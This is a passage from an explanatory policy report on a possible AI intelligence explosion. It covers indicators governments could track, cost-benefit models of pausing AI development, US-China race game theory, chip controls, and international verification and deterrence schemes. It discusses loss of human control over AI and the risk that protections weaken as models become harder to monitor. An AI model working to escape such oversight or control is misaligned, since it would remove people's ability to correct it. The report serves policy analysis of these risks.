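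These numbers are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through personal contacts. One author alone developed the categories for the answers, and the team used an AI model to sort some positions into groups.

### What a government would need to measure

No single number can tell a government that an explosion has begun. A rising share of automated work might have little effect on speed, and faster progress might come from more chips. The clearest warning would be a series of improvements that came faster and faster while computing power and staff grew no more quickly than before. Most of the information needed to recognise it is inside the companies:

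| Question | What to measure | Who has the information now |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the research does AI do? | The share of research contributions that AI produces, and its success on real research tasks | Each company. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some figures, using their own methods. |
| Is progress speeding up? | Gains in algorithmic efficiency and test scores, including those of unreleased models | Each company. METR has seen Anthropic's data, but the public has seen only part of it. |
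| Could the speed-up sustain itself? | Spending on staff, experiments and AI workers, from which researchers could estimate r | Each company. The public has too little data for a good estimate. |
| What is slowing it down? | Limits on computing power and data, the length of training runs, and the tasks that still need people | Each company. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis. |
| Are people still in control? | Decisions to widen a model's internal use, oversight of its work, and incidents | Each company, plus any investigators it admits. |

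A government would also need these figures often. In Chan and colleagues' illustration, software quality doubles three times in about ten and a half months. With one report a year, officials could first learn of the acceleration after quality had risen more than eightfold.

Turning an indicator into a legal trigger is harder. A forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a threshold is, the less closely it tracks the explosion people worry about. A company could pass a fixed test without being near an explosion, or approach one in a way the test did not measure. Several participants therefore preferred transparency, which would let officials change their view as new evidence arrived.

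The redactions in METR's report strengthen the case for confidential reporting to a government. McCandlish may be right that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help rivals go faster, but officials could read the same evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena it. OpenAI supports a legal duty to report indicators of RSI publicly, which would let outside researchers compare companies. A law could require companies to publish summary figures in a standard form and give officials confidential access to the underlying data.

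Chan and colleagues put visibility first among their three priorities for governments. Besides reporting, they suggest that independent auditors or government bodies evaluate models before a company uses them internally. Their second priority is developing ways to steer and constrain an explosion. For instance, governments could require companies to run certain automated research systems on isolated networks, or direct public money towards safety research. Chan and colleagues share the worry that officials could use such powers to favour one company.

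Their third priority is to prepare society for an explosion that nobody stops. Governments would need emergency plans for sudden job losses or a loss of control, better medical defences against AI-assisted biological attacks, and safeguards to keep officials' use of AI within the law. These preparations can take years, so a government that waited for clear evidence of an explosion might start too late.

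The think tank IFP reached a similar conclusion when it examined the July letter on pacing, which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed. It found evidence that companies are moving rapidly towards fully automated research, but less understanding of how much this would speed up AI or what risks it would bring. IFP still thinks some preparation is justified. Better measurement and emergency planning would be useful even if r were below 1, whereas the value of a pause depends much more on whether an explosion is close.

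## What a delay would cost and what it would buy

Delaying AI postpones whatever good it would do, but may also lower the chance that it causes a catastrophe. A year's delay breaks even if it lowers that chance just enough to offset the postponed benefits. Estimates of the chance vary enormously, but anyone can calculate the break-even reduction from more ordinary numbers, mainly how many people die each year and how many of those deaths AI could prevent.

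Supporters of rapid progress expect very large benefits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), expects an aligned superintelligence to cure all diseases, reverse ageing, and help protect people from war and new bioweapons. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), considers a scenario in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years.

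### The break-even point

About 170,000 people die every day, by Bostrom's figure. That is 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive. Suppose that AI would either end all these deaths or kill everyone at once, and count only people now living. Let m be the share who die in a year, p₀ the chance that AI kills everyone if it is launched now, and p₁ the chance if it is launched a year later.

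1. If AI launches now, the expected share of people who survive is 1 − p₀.
2. If it launches in a year, the share is (1 − m) × (1 − p₁), because some people die while waiting.
3. The two are equal when p₀ − p₁ = m × (1 − p₁).

When the risk is low, the required fall in risk is close to m, or 0.75 percentage points. It is smaller when the risk is high, because many of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

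| Chance of killing everyone if AI launches now | Fall that pays for a year's delay | That fall as a share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 points | 75% |
| 10% | 0.68 points | 6.8% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.8% |
| 75% | 0.19 points | 0.25% |

To justify a delay, someone who puts the risk at 1% would need to believe that a year's work could remove three-quarters of it. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, removing about a fifteenth is enough.

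An AI that ended all deaths is an extreme assumption. If it prevented only a tenth of them, the break-even point at low risk would be about 0.075 percentage points. Counting years of life rather than lives could lower it further. If each prevented death gave someone 20 more years, while a catastrophe took 40 years from the average person, a fall of about 0.04 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe would offset a one-year delay. Medical researchers could also keep using existing models during a pause on training, so the only lives lost to the pause would be those that required a stronger model to save.

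A shorter delay needs a smaller reduction in risk to justify it. Eli Lifland estimates that Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. Even if AI would end all deaths, a two-month delay would be justified if it cut the risk by about 0.12 percentage points.

Counting future generations lowers the break-even point much further. If extinction would also prevent the births of ten times as many people as are alive now, the loss would be eleven times as large, and the required fall would drop from 0.75 points to about 0.07. With a thousand times as many, it would be less than 0.001.

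However, the reduction in AI risk needed to justify a delay never quite reaches zero, because a delay leaves humanity exposed to other threats that AI might remove. Suppose that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and similar dangers carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and that AI would end them. A year's delay would then have to reduce the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these two kinds of risk against each other. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few percent.

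### Bostrom on timing

In his paper, Bostrom considers only people alive today. He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left without it and about 1,400 with it, because everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If p is the risk that launching kills everyone, then launching raises life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when p is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cut-off would be 33%.

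These cut-offs compare building superintelligence with never building it, so they are not arguments against a delay. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient might accept a high risk of dying in surgery and still wait for a better surgeon.

He then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the wait that maximises life expectancy when the risk falls by a constant percentage each year:

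| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast safety research makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow research makes it pointless. The longest waits lie between these extremes.

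Many of these waits are probably too short. To get an average of 40 remaining years from a constant death rate, Bostrom assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies each year. The actual figure is 0.75%, because most people are decades from death. The model therefore counts more than three times as many deaths during a short delay as would actually occur. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the table gives a wait of 8.1 months, but the same formula gives about 11 years with a death rate of 0.75%. That is somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the best wait would still be years rather than months.

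In later versions of his model, Bostrom discounts future years and assumes that each extra year of life adds less value than the one before. These changes often make the best launch date later, but the risk on that date can still be large. In one version, a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year is still 20.6% at launch.

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) quickly and then pause before deploying it fully. The advice depends on his assumption that safety research speeds up sharply once researchers can study the finished system. In his scenarios, the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year until that point, then at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, before progress slows again.

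Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 20%, and it falls by 5% a year until then. The best pause after AGI arrives would then be about nine months. But if people could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, they would do best to reach it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

Bostrom also considers safety tests. If they are available, the best plan is to launch when the results are good enough and keep working until then, rather than to set a date in advance. He notes that this helps only if decision-makers are willing to let the results change their plans.

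The best launch date also differs from person to person. The old and the sick have less time to wait, and people whose lives are poor or miserable have less to lose from an early launch. Giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore shortens the best delay. Bostrom stresses that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Replies to Bostrom

Olle Häggström, who wants the industry to stop, calls Bostrom's paper accelerationist. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out future generations, which Bostrom's earlier work did much to make central to the subject, and that it mostly counts people's wellbeing rather than what they want. He expects that most people, if asked what chance of being killed in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would find the question absurd rather than agree to even 1%. That is a guess about public opinion, but the gap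 between wellbeing and what people want is real, because a person may refuse a gamble that raises their life expectancy. Häggström would want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence.

Bostrom answered similar criticism in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks the view that only living people matter could be part of a more complete one, though he does not claim that it is correct. He also argues that governments act more as if they cared about existing citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. A critic replied that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and nuclear waste, and that nearly any politician would regard human extinction as terrible even if everyone now alive lived out a happy life first.

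Both descriptions of governments may be right, but even a modest concern for the future changes the calculation. If people thought the loss of all future generations was only as bad as the deaths of everyone now living, the break-even point would halve. Bostrom's results therefore apply to readers who give the future almost no weight, and few people who make such decisions would say they do.

### Jones on wealth and longer lives

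Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. His answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, but if γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing approaches a limit however much consumption grows. Jones assumes that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times the average person's annual consumption.

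In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. If γ is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should not run it at all for any γ that Jones tries. He chose these risks only for illustration.

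His second model has a single risk of extinction, at the moment people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, growth rises to 10%, and the death rate either stays the same or halves. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking if the alternative is never adopting AI. His equations also give the break-even point for a one-year delay, which he does not report:

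| γ | Highest acceptable risk, growth only | Break-even for a year's delay, growth only | Highest acceptable risk, growth and half the deaths | Break-even for a year's delay, growth and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 0.70 points | 57% | 1.10 points |
| 2 | 4.9% | 0.19 points | 29% | 0.64 points |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.11 points | 26.5% | 0.58 points |

The break-even figures assume a low starting risk and would be smaller for a high one.

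Once γ is 2 or more, longer lives matter much more than wealth. When γ is 2, infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk from 4.9% to only 7.1%, whereas halving the death rate would raise it to 29%. In this model, extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. The case for hurrying is therefore strongest if AI would quickly extend lives, and much weaker if it would mainly make people richer.

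The table also shows how someone could accept a large risk and still want a delay. When γ is 2 and AI halves the death rate, adopting AI at a 29% risk is no worse than never adopting it, but cutting the risk by well under one percentage point is enough to justify a year's delay.

In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth. But it raises the acceptable risk above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because all later generations would live longer too. The comparison is again between adopting AI and never adopting it. After a one-year delay, nearly all later generations could still live longer.

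Jones says it may be best to delay AI while safety work can still lower the risk, and to use calculations like his once it no longer can. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extends the model to cover pauses, and in his corrected code, from August 2025, some pauses are worthwhile. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the risk they should accept.

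### Does extra time make AI safer?

Bostrom assumes a rate of safety progress, while Jones leaves that rate out. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Gan models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than from data.

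If a regulator wants to keep the chance of catastrophe to about 1% a month without delaying any stage of development by more than a year, safety research must by the end have made the most capable model about 57 times safer than it would otherwise be. That means halving the risk nearly six times. In Gan's central case, each halving takes 2.9 months if a company devotes all its computing power to safety, so the work takes about 17 of the 30 months available. If research is half as productive, the work takes about 34 months, and the regulator cannot meet both limits.

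In one plan Gan studies, a company first works only on safety and then resumes development at its original pace. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet both promises. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from the company's services over five years.

A delay can be worthwhile even if safety research is much less productive than in Gan's central case. If it were ten times less productive, a company that spent a whole year on safety alone would still cut a 10% risk to about 7.5%. That reduction is nearly four times what is needed to justify the year's delay. The same work would cut a 1% risk by only about 0.25 percentage points, which is too little to justify the delay if AI would end all deaths.

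There is still only indirect evidence of how productive safety research is. Amodei wants another year or two because he considers today's models better research subjects, but learning about a danger does not necessarily reduce it. Some protections may also become less effective as models get harder to monitor. Gan finds that if safety knowledge loses value in this way, research must be more productive for a regulator to keep both promises.

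Researchers could test directly whether a delay helps by holding a model's capabilities fixed for several months while they worked on its alignment. Outside evaluators could then check whether the model broke rules less often in situations the researchers had not prepared it for. This would not measure the chance of extinction, but repeated failure to improve would be good evidence that the extra time was achieving little.

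Another possibility is that safety researchers need the next generation of models more than they need time. Bostrom advises hurrying and then pausing for this reason. If a pause in 2023 would have been too early to be useful, as Amodei thinks, a pause now might also be too early. Bostrom adds that people who saw no benefit from an early pause might refuse a later one that mattered more.

But developers who wait for a better research subject must build a more dangerous system first. Gan distinguishes the danger of creating a stronger model from the danger of operating one, which builds up month by month. While it lasts, a pause removes only the first danger. A late pause also can't undo an accident that has already happened. The need for better research subjects therefore doesn't rule out a pause, but it is a reason to time one carefully and to make sure beforehand that somebody can impose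 it.

### When hardware accumulates

A pause might also make later progress faster. Bostrom warns that if companies keep improving chips and algorithms in the meantime, AI could advance explosively when the pause ends, and society would have had less time to adapt to weaker systems.

Gan's model can be used to estimate the size of this effect. Computing power in the model doubles every six months, so a company would have four times as much after a year's pause. If that doubles the speed of research, as in Gan's example, the 18 months of development would take about 11. Development would finish only about five months late, but each stage would leave less time to notice and correct mistakes. The benefits of AI would also arrive about five months late rather than a full year, so fewer people would die waiting for them.

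A regulator could prevent most of this acceleration by limiting how much computing power companies use for capabilities research after the pause. In Gan's model, a company that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. The objection therefore applies mainly to a pause that ends with no further limits. It is also hard to reconcile with the momentum argument that a pause would scare investors away, because companies that lost their funding could not keep buying chips as fast as before.

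### When cautious developers lose their lead

A delay can also let less careful developers catch up. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at only a few months.

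Losing the lead could easily matter more than the deaths that AI would have prevented during the delay. Suppose the leading developer's AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a year's delay creates a one-in-five chance that a developer with a 20% risk gets there first. That adds about two percentage points to the overall risk. To justify the delay, safety research would then have to cut the risk by about 2.7 points, rather than the 0.7 needed if the lead were secure. If the rival stopped as well, most of this added risk would disappear.

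## Would rival companies and countries stop too?

A delay is much less risky if rivals slow down too. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doubts that they would, and Trump rejects any slowdown mainly for the same reason.

### The race argument

The race argument assumes that two rivals each rank four outcomes in the same order, from best to worst:

1. It races while the other pauses.
2. Both pause.
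3. Both race.
4. It pauses while the other races.

With this ranking, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race, even though each would prefer that they both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can apply to companies competing for customers and researchers as well as to countries competing for power.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) put the argument into a mathematical model of two states. In the model, a state that pauses takes every precaution and creates no risk of catastrophe. A state that races is more likely to reach superintelligence first, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control. The 15% is their judgement, based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of researchers put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10% or more.

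In the harshest version of the model, the winner takes everything. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs both states an amount C. If C is 1, a catastrophe is as far below a safe loss as a safe win is above it. For two equally capable states that are fairly sure what superintelligence would take to build, the model's formulas give these average payoffs, with A's first:

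| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.57 |
| A races | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.28 |

If B pauses, A gets 0.57 by racing and 0.50 by pausing. If B races, A gets 0.28 by racing and only 0.06 by pausing. Pausing alone is a bad choice for A. It cuts A's chance of winning from 50% to 18% but lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%, because B would probably win instead with an equally risky system.

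### How a worse catastrophe changes the best choice

The ranking changes as C rises, because racing then puts more at stake. The same formulas give one state's payoffs for three values of C:

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | It races alone | Both race | It pauses alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Do what the rival does |
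| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

Once C reaches about 1.6, a state has no reason to break a joint pause. Once it reaches about 8.9, the state should pause even if its rival races. Between those values, the decision depends on how likely the state thinks its rival is to pause. If C is 3, for example, it should pause if it puts that chance at 48% or higher.

A government that believed losing control would kill all its citizens could easily put C above 1.6. But it would also have to think the danger likely enough. If racing carried a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, C would have to reach 2.9 before a joint pause held. A president who considers the warnings a hoax would see no reason to stop at any value of C. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the new national safety institutes as evidence that governments'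 fear of losing control is rising. These show that officials take the subject seriously, but they are weak evidence that any of them would give up a lead.

A joint pause is also harder for the state that is behind. If the leader would win 75% of the time when both behaved alike, it would keep to a joint pause once C reached 0.3, while the follower would do so only once C reached 2.9. A smaller prize makes the pause easier for both. For example, if the loser still got 30% of the winner's benefits, equal rivals would keep to a joint pause once C reached 0.8.

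*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But it objects that Amodei never shows how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination, when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If Bauschard is right, winning would bring less than advocates of racing assume, and a joint pause would be easier to keep.

The model is limited to two players who each choose once, and Roussel and colleagues expect that a pause would be harder to sustain with more players. A "pause" in the model also ends with one player building superintelligence safely, and two equal rivals each have an even chance of being first. The model therefore fits a temporary halt for safety work better than a permanent ban, under which nobody would win. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future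 of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Still, the model is enough to show that racing is not always the self-interested choice.

### How much delay the American lead would cover

Estimates of the American lead over China mostly fall between six months and a year. Amodei says it is rarely more than six to twelve months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk. The newsletter estimates a lag about two months longer, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

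If China kept its present pace, each month of American delay would shorten the lead by a month. The table applies this to a delay of about two months, which is what Lifland expects Amodei's waiting period to add, and to a delay of a year, the least Amodei hopes to gain.

| Estimate | Lead now | After a two-month delay | After a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | 2 to 5 months ahead | 5 to 8 months behind |
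| Epoch AI | About 7 months | About 5 months ahead | About 5 months behind |
| ChinaTalk, counting unreleased models | About 9 months | About 7 months ahead | About 3 months behind |
| Amodei | At most 6 to 12 months | At most 4 to 10 months ahead | Level at best |

On all these estimates, the waiting period is short enough for the United States to observe without an agreement with China, but a full year's delay without one would be too long.

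Chinese progress might slow, however, because part of it depends on American progress. Chinese companies train on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation, and copy methods that American companies have already tested. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader, and estimates that without it China would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would go about six months without new American models to learn from.

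Limits on computing power might also shrink the American lead less than one might expect. IFP estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, and that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so an American company that gave up half its computing power would lose roughly three months of its lead. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

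Chinese companies' reliance on copying American models gives less protection in coding, the area that matters most for an intelligence explosion. American companies now hide their models' full reasoning, but a customer who uses a model to write software can still see which files it edits and which tests it runs. Chinese companies can train on those steps, and coding seems to be where they are closest to the American frontier. Once they caught up with a halted frontier, they would have little left to copy, but they could continue more slowly with their own research.

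The leads could disappear much faster once AI does all AI research. Rodriguez (2026) points out that a company with thousands of automated researchers might then do several months' work during a rival's one-month pause. If a follower's research ran at five times today's speed, it would close a seven-month lead in about six weeks while the leader paused. A company or country that pauses alone would therefore lose the least ground by doing so before research is fully automated.

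### Chip controls and China's reply

Amodei wants to widen the lead so that the United States can slow down without falling behind. In September he asked the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. He also backs three bills to tighten export controls, which lawmakers want to attach to defence legislation that must pass before the end of 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

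The case for controls depends on a large gap in hardware. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Anthropic also cites an analysis in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei reaches only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

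Critics can point out that Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones despite the controls. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes several weaknesses in the controls. Chinese companies rent advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Trump has also been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, although Beijing has avoided them to build up its own industry. China can also respond to tighter controls by restricting rare earths, which American missiles and drones need.

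Both sides may be partly right. Chip controls can limit how many large models China trains and how many automated AI researchers it runs, even if they don't stop it from copying American models a few months later. The controls would help most in a race between automated workforces, provided Washington also closed the rental loophole, and least if a new training method needed little computing power.

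The controls also make an agreement harder to reach. China's commerce ministry answered Amodei's September essay within two days, and Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Beijing rejected the plan. CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”* collects further reactions:

- The state-backed newspaper Global Times wrote that the plan was meant to "curb China's AI development" through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies.
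- Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, linked Amodei's stance to commercial pressure from cheap Chinese open-source models.
- The foreign ministry called for an "open, inclusive" approach to AI and an end to "fear-mongering and confrontation".

These replies reject a plan that combines a slowdown with chip controls, but leave open whether China would accept equal limits on both countries. They also contain no offer of Chinese restraint, and some Chinese companies are openly aiming for superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards it with more than $53 billion of investment.

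An American government therefore has to choose how to use its chip controls. It could keep them permanently to help it slow down alone, or it could offer to relax them in exchange for Chinese limits and inspections, but it would be difficult to do both with the same chips.

### What inspectors could check

Even imperfect verification can discourage cheating on an agreement. In the payoff table with C at 1, a state that secretly breaks a joint pause gains 0.07. If getting caught left it with nothing, a 13% chance of detection would cancel that gain. A state that keeps the agreement needs much more assurance, because its payoff falls from 0.50 to 0.06 if the other state cheats undetected.

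The most detailed published scheme comes from four researchers at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, rely on the fact that large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a small number of suppliers. Verification would then proceed in steps:

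1. Governments find the chips that already exist. They combine sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.
2. They follow new chips from the factory, so that nobody can divert them.
3. Owners bring their chips to monitored sites. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip, anywhere else. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
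4. Inspectors with continuous physical access check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do part of this work.
5. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers help to uncover forbidden research.

The limit of 16 chips would work quite well against a single hidden site. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about two weeks to perform 10^22 operations and four years to perform 10^24. But fifty such groups, together worth about $25 million, could in principle reach 10^24 in a month. Communication between sites would slow them down, but an intelligence agency could still afford to try.

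Software research would be much harder to detect. A researcher can test many ideas in small experiments, and a better algorithm fits on a memory stick. If better software kept doubling training efficiency about every 4.5 months, then within 15 months a run of 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as one that now takes 10^25. Halting large training runs would probably slow this progress but would not end it.

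Automated research adds a problem that step 4 does not solve. An AI system that designs its successor is an existing model in use, so a chip monitor might record it as permitted work. Inspectors would have to know what the model was working on. That would require access to company records, which would increase the risk of exposing commercial or military secrets.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as alignment research requires, potentially decades. People could continue to use today's AI. New training would fall under three rules:

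| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill and about a thousandth of what today's leading models use. It would have forbidden the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that used about 4 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues set it this low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, and because the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. The parties could change the limits later.

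To deal with the software problem, the draft also forbids research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would undermine verification. This part would intrude most on ordinary scientific work, because it could apply to a mathematician with a laptop, whereas a chip limit affects a few large companies. A government could also use the ban as a pretext to investigate people it disliked.

Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead an executive council, and other countries would join over time. Members could put pressure on outsiders through export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and could disrupt a project to build superintelligence if nothing else worked. The agreement would need nearly every country to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries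 paused without global enforcement, they estimate that the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

They acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, put sensitive information at risk, and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective if governments wait.

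### Plan A

The AI Futures Project would let development continue slowly. In its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. Thomas Larsen, a member of the group, wants the transition to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

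The plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* depends on a joint regulator. Each country would move its chips to licensed sites that the other could audit, though some of the monitoring technology is still one or two years away. If the deal collapsed, each side's newest computers would be on territory the other could reach, so a country that cheated would risk losing the machines it needed.

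Plan A also differs from the MIRI draft on software. It makes AI research public, so that no company can hide a dangerous breakthrough, and steers companies towards progress through larger training runs, which inspectors can count. This is less repressive than a research ban, but published research also reaches people outside the agreement, so the joint regulator would still have to find any chips they used.

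The main objections to Plan A are political. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that verification doesn't settle who would keep the technological lead. The plan gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington may refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan has no real procedures for making decisions, a serious gap because officials from both countries would have to decide together whether a model was safe enough for the next step.

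Plan A may not have to begin with a treaty. In an interview introduced by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, recommends regulating at home first because slowing American AI would slow Chinese AI too. That fits ChinaTalk's evidence on drafting. A modest American slowdown could therefore start before negotiations finish, but the American lead would probably run out long before 2040.

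The project also sketches four alternatives to Plan A, and Timewell summarises them. Plan B is to sabotage China's AI development, Plan C is to use some of the American lead to work on safety, Plan D is to race at full speed, and Plan S is to halt indefinitely. Amodei's proposals for domestic law are closest to Plan C, while the MIRI draft is a version of Plan S.

### Deterrence instead of trust

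In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI work at Meta, argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate it. It would start with spying and cyberattacks on the training run, and would physically attack data centres only as a last resort. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

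They want governments to make the threat clearer and safer by spelling out how a conflict might escalate, building data centres away from cities, and giving one another enough information to avoid attacking by mistake. Governments would also keep chips and the most dangerous models away from terrorists and hostile states, and compete in ordinary uses of AI. None of this requires the two governments to trust each other or to agree on who leads.

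In the payoff table, sabotage works like a penalty for racing alone. With C at 1, a 13% chance of losing everything to sabotage would be enough to make racing alone no better than a joint pause, just as with detection by inspectors. This calculation assumes that the rival notices in time, and it ignores the risk that an attack on a data centre starts a war.

A large new data centre is visible from space, but an intelligence explosion driven by software could happen inside an existing one, and from outside it might look like a company serving its customers. The rival would have to rely on spies and guess when ordinary research had become a bid for dominance. It could act too late to deter anything, or so early that it attacked a harmless project. The inspections in the MIRI draft and Plan A would reduce both kinds of mistake, so even a government that preferred deterrence to a treaty would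 have reasons to let inspectors in.

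## How AI companies have decided so far

No treaty or federal statute yet requires a frontier developer to wait before it trains a model or uses one in its own research, so executives at a few companies make most of these decisions. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their most advanced work, in one case for only 11 days. Their record is the best available evidence of what voluntary restraint can achieve.

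### Who can say no

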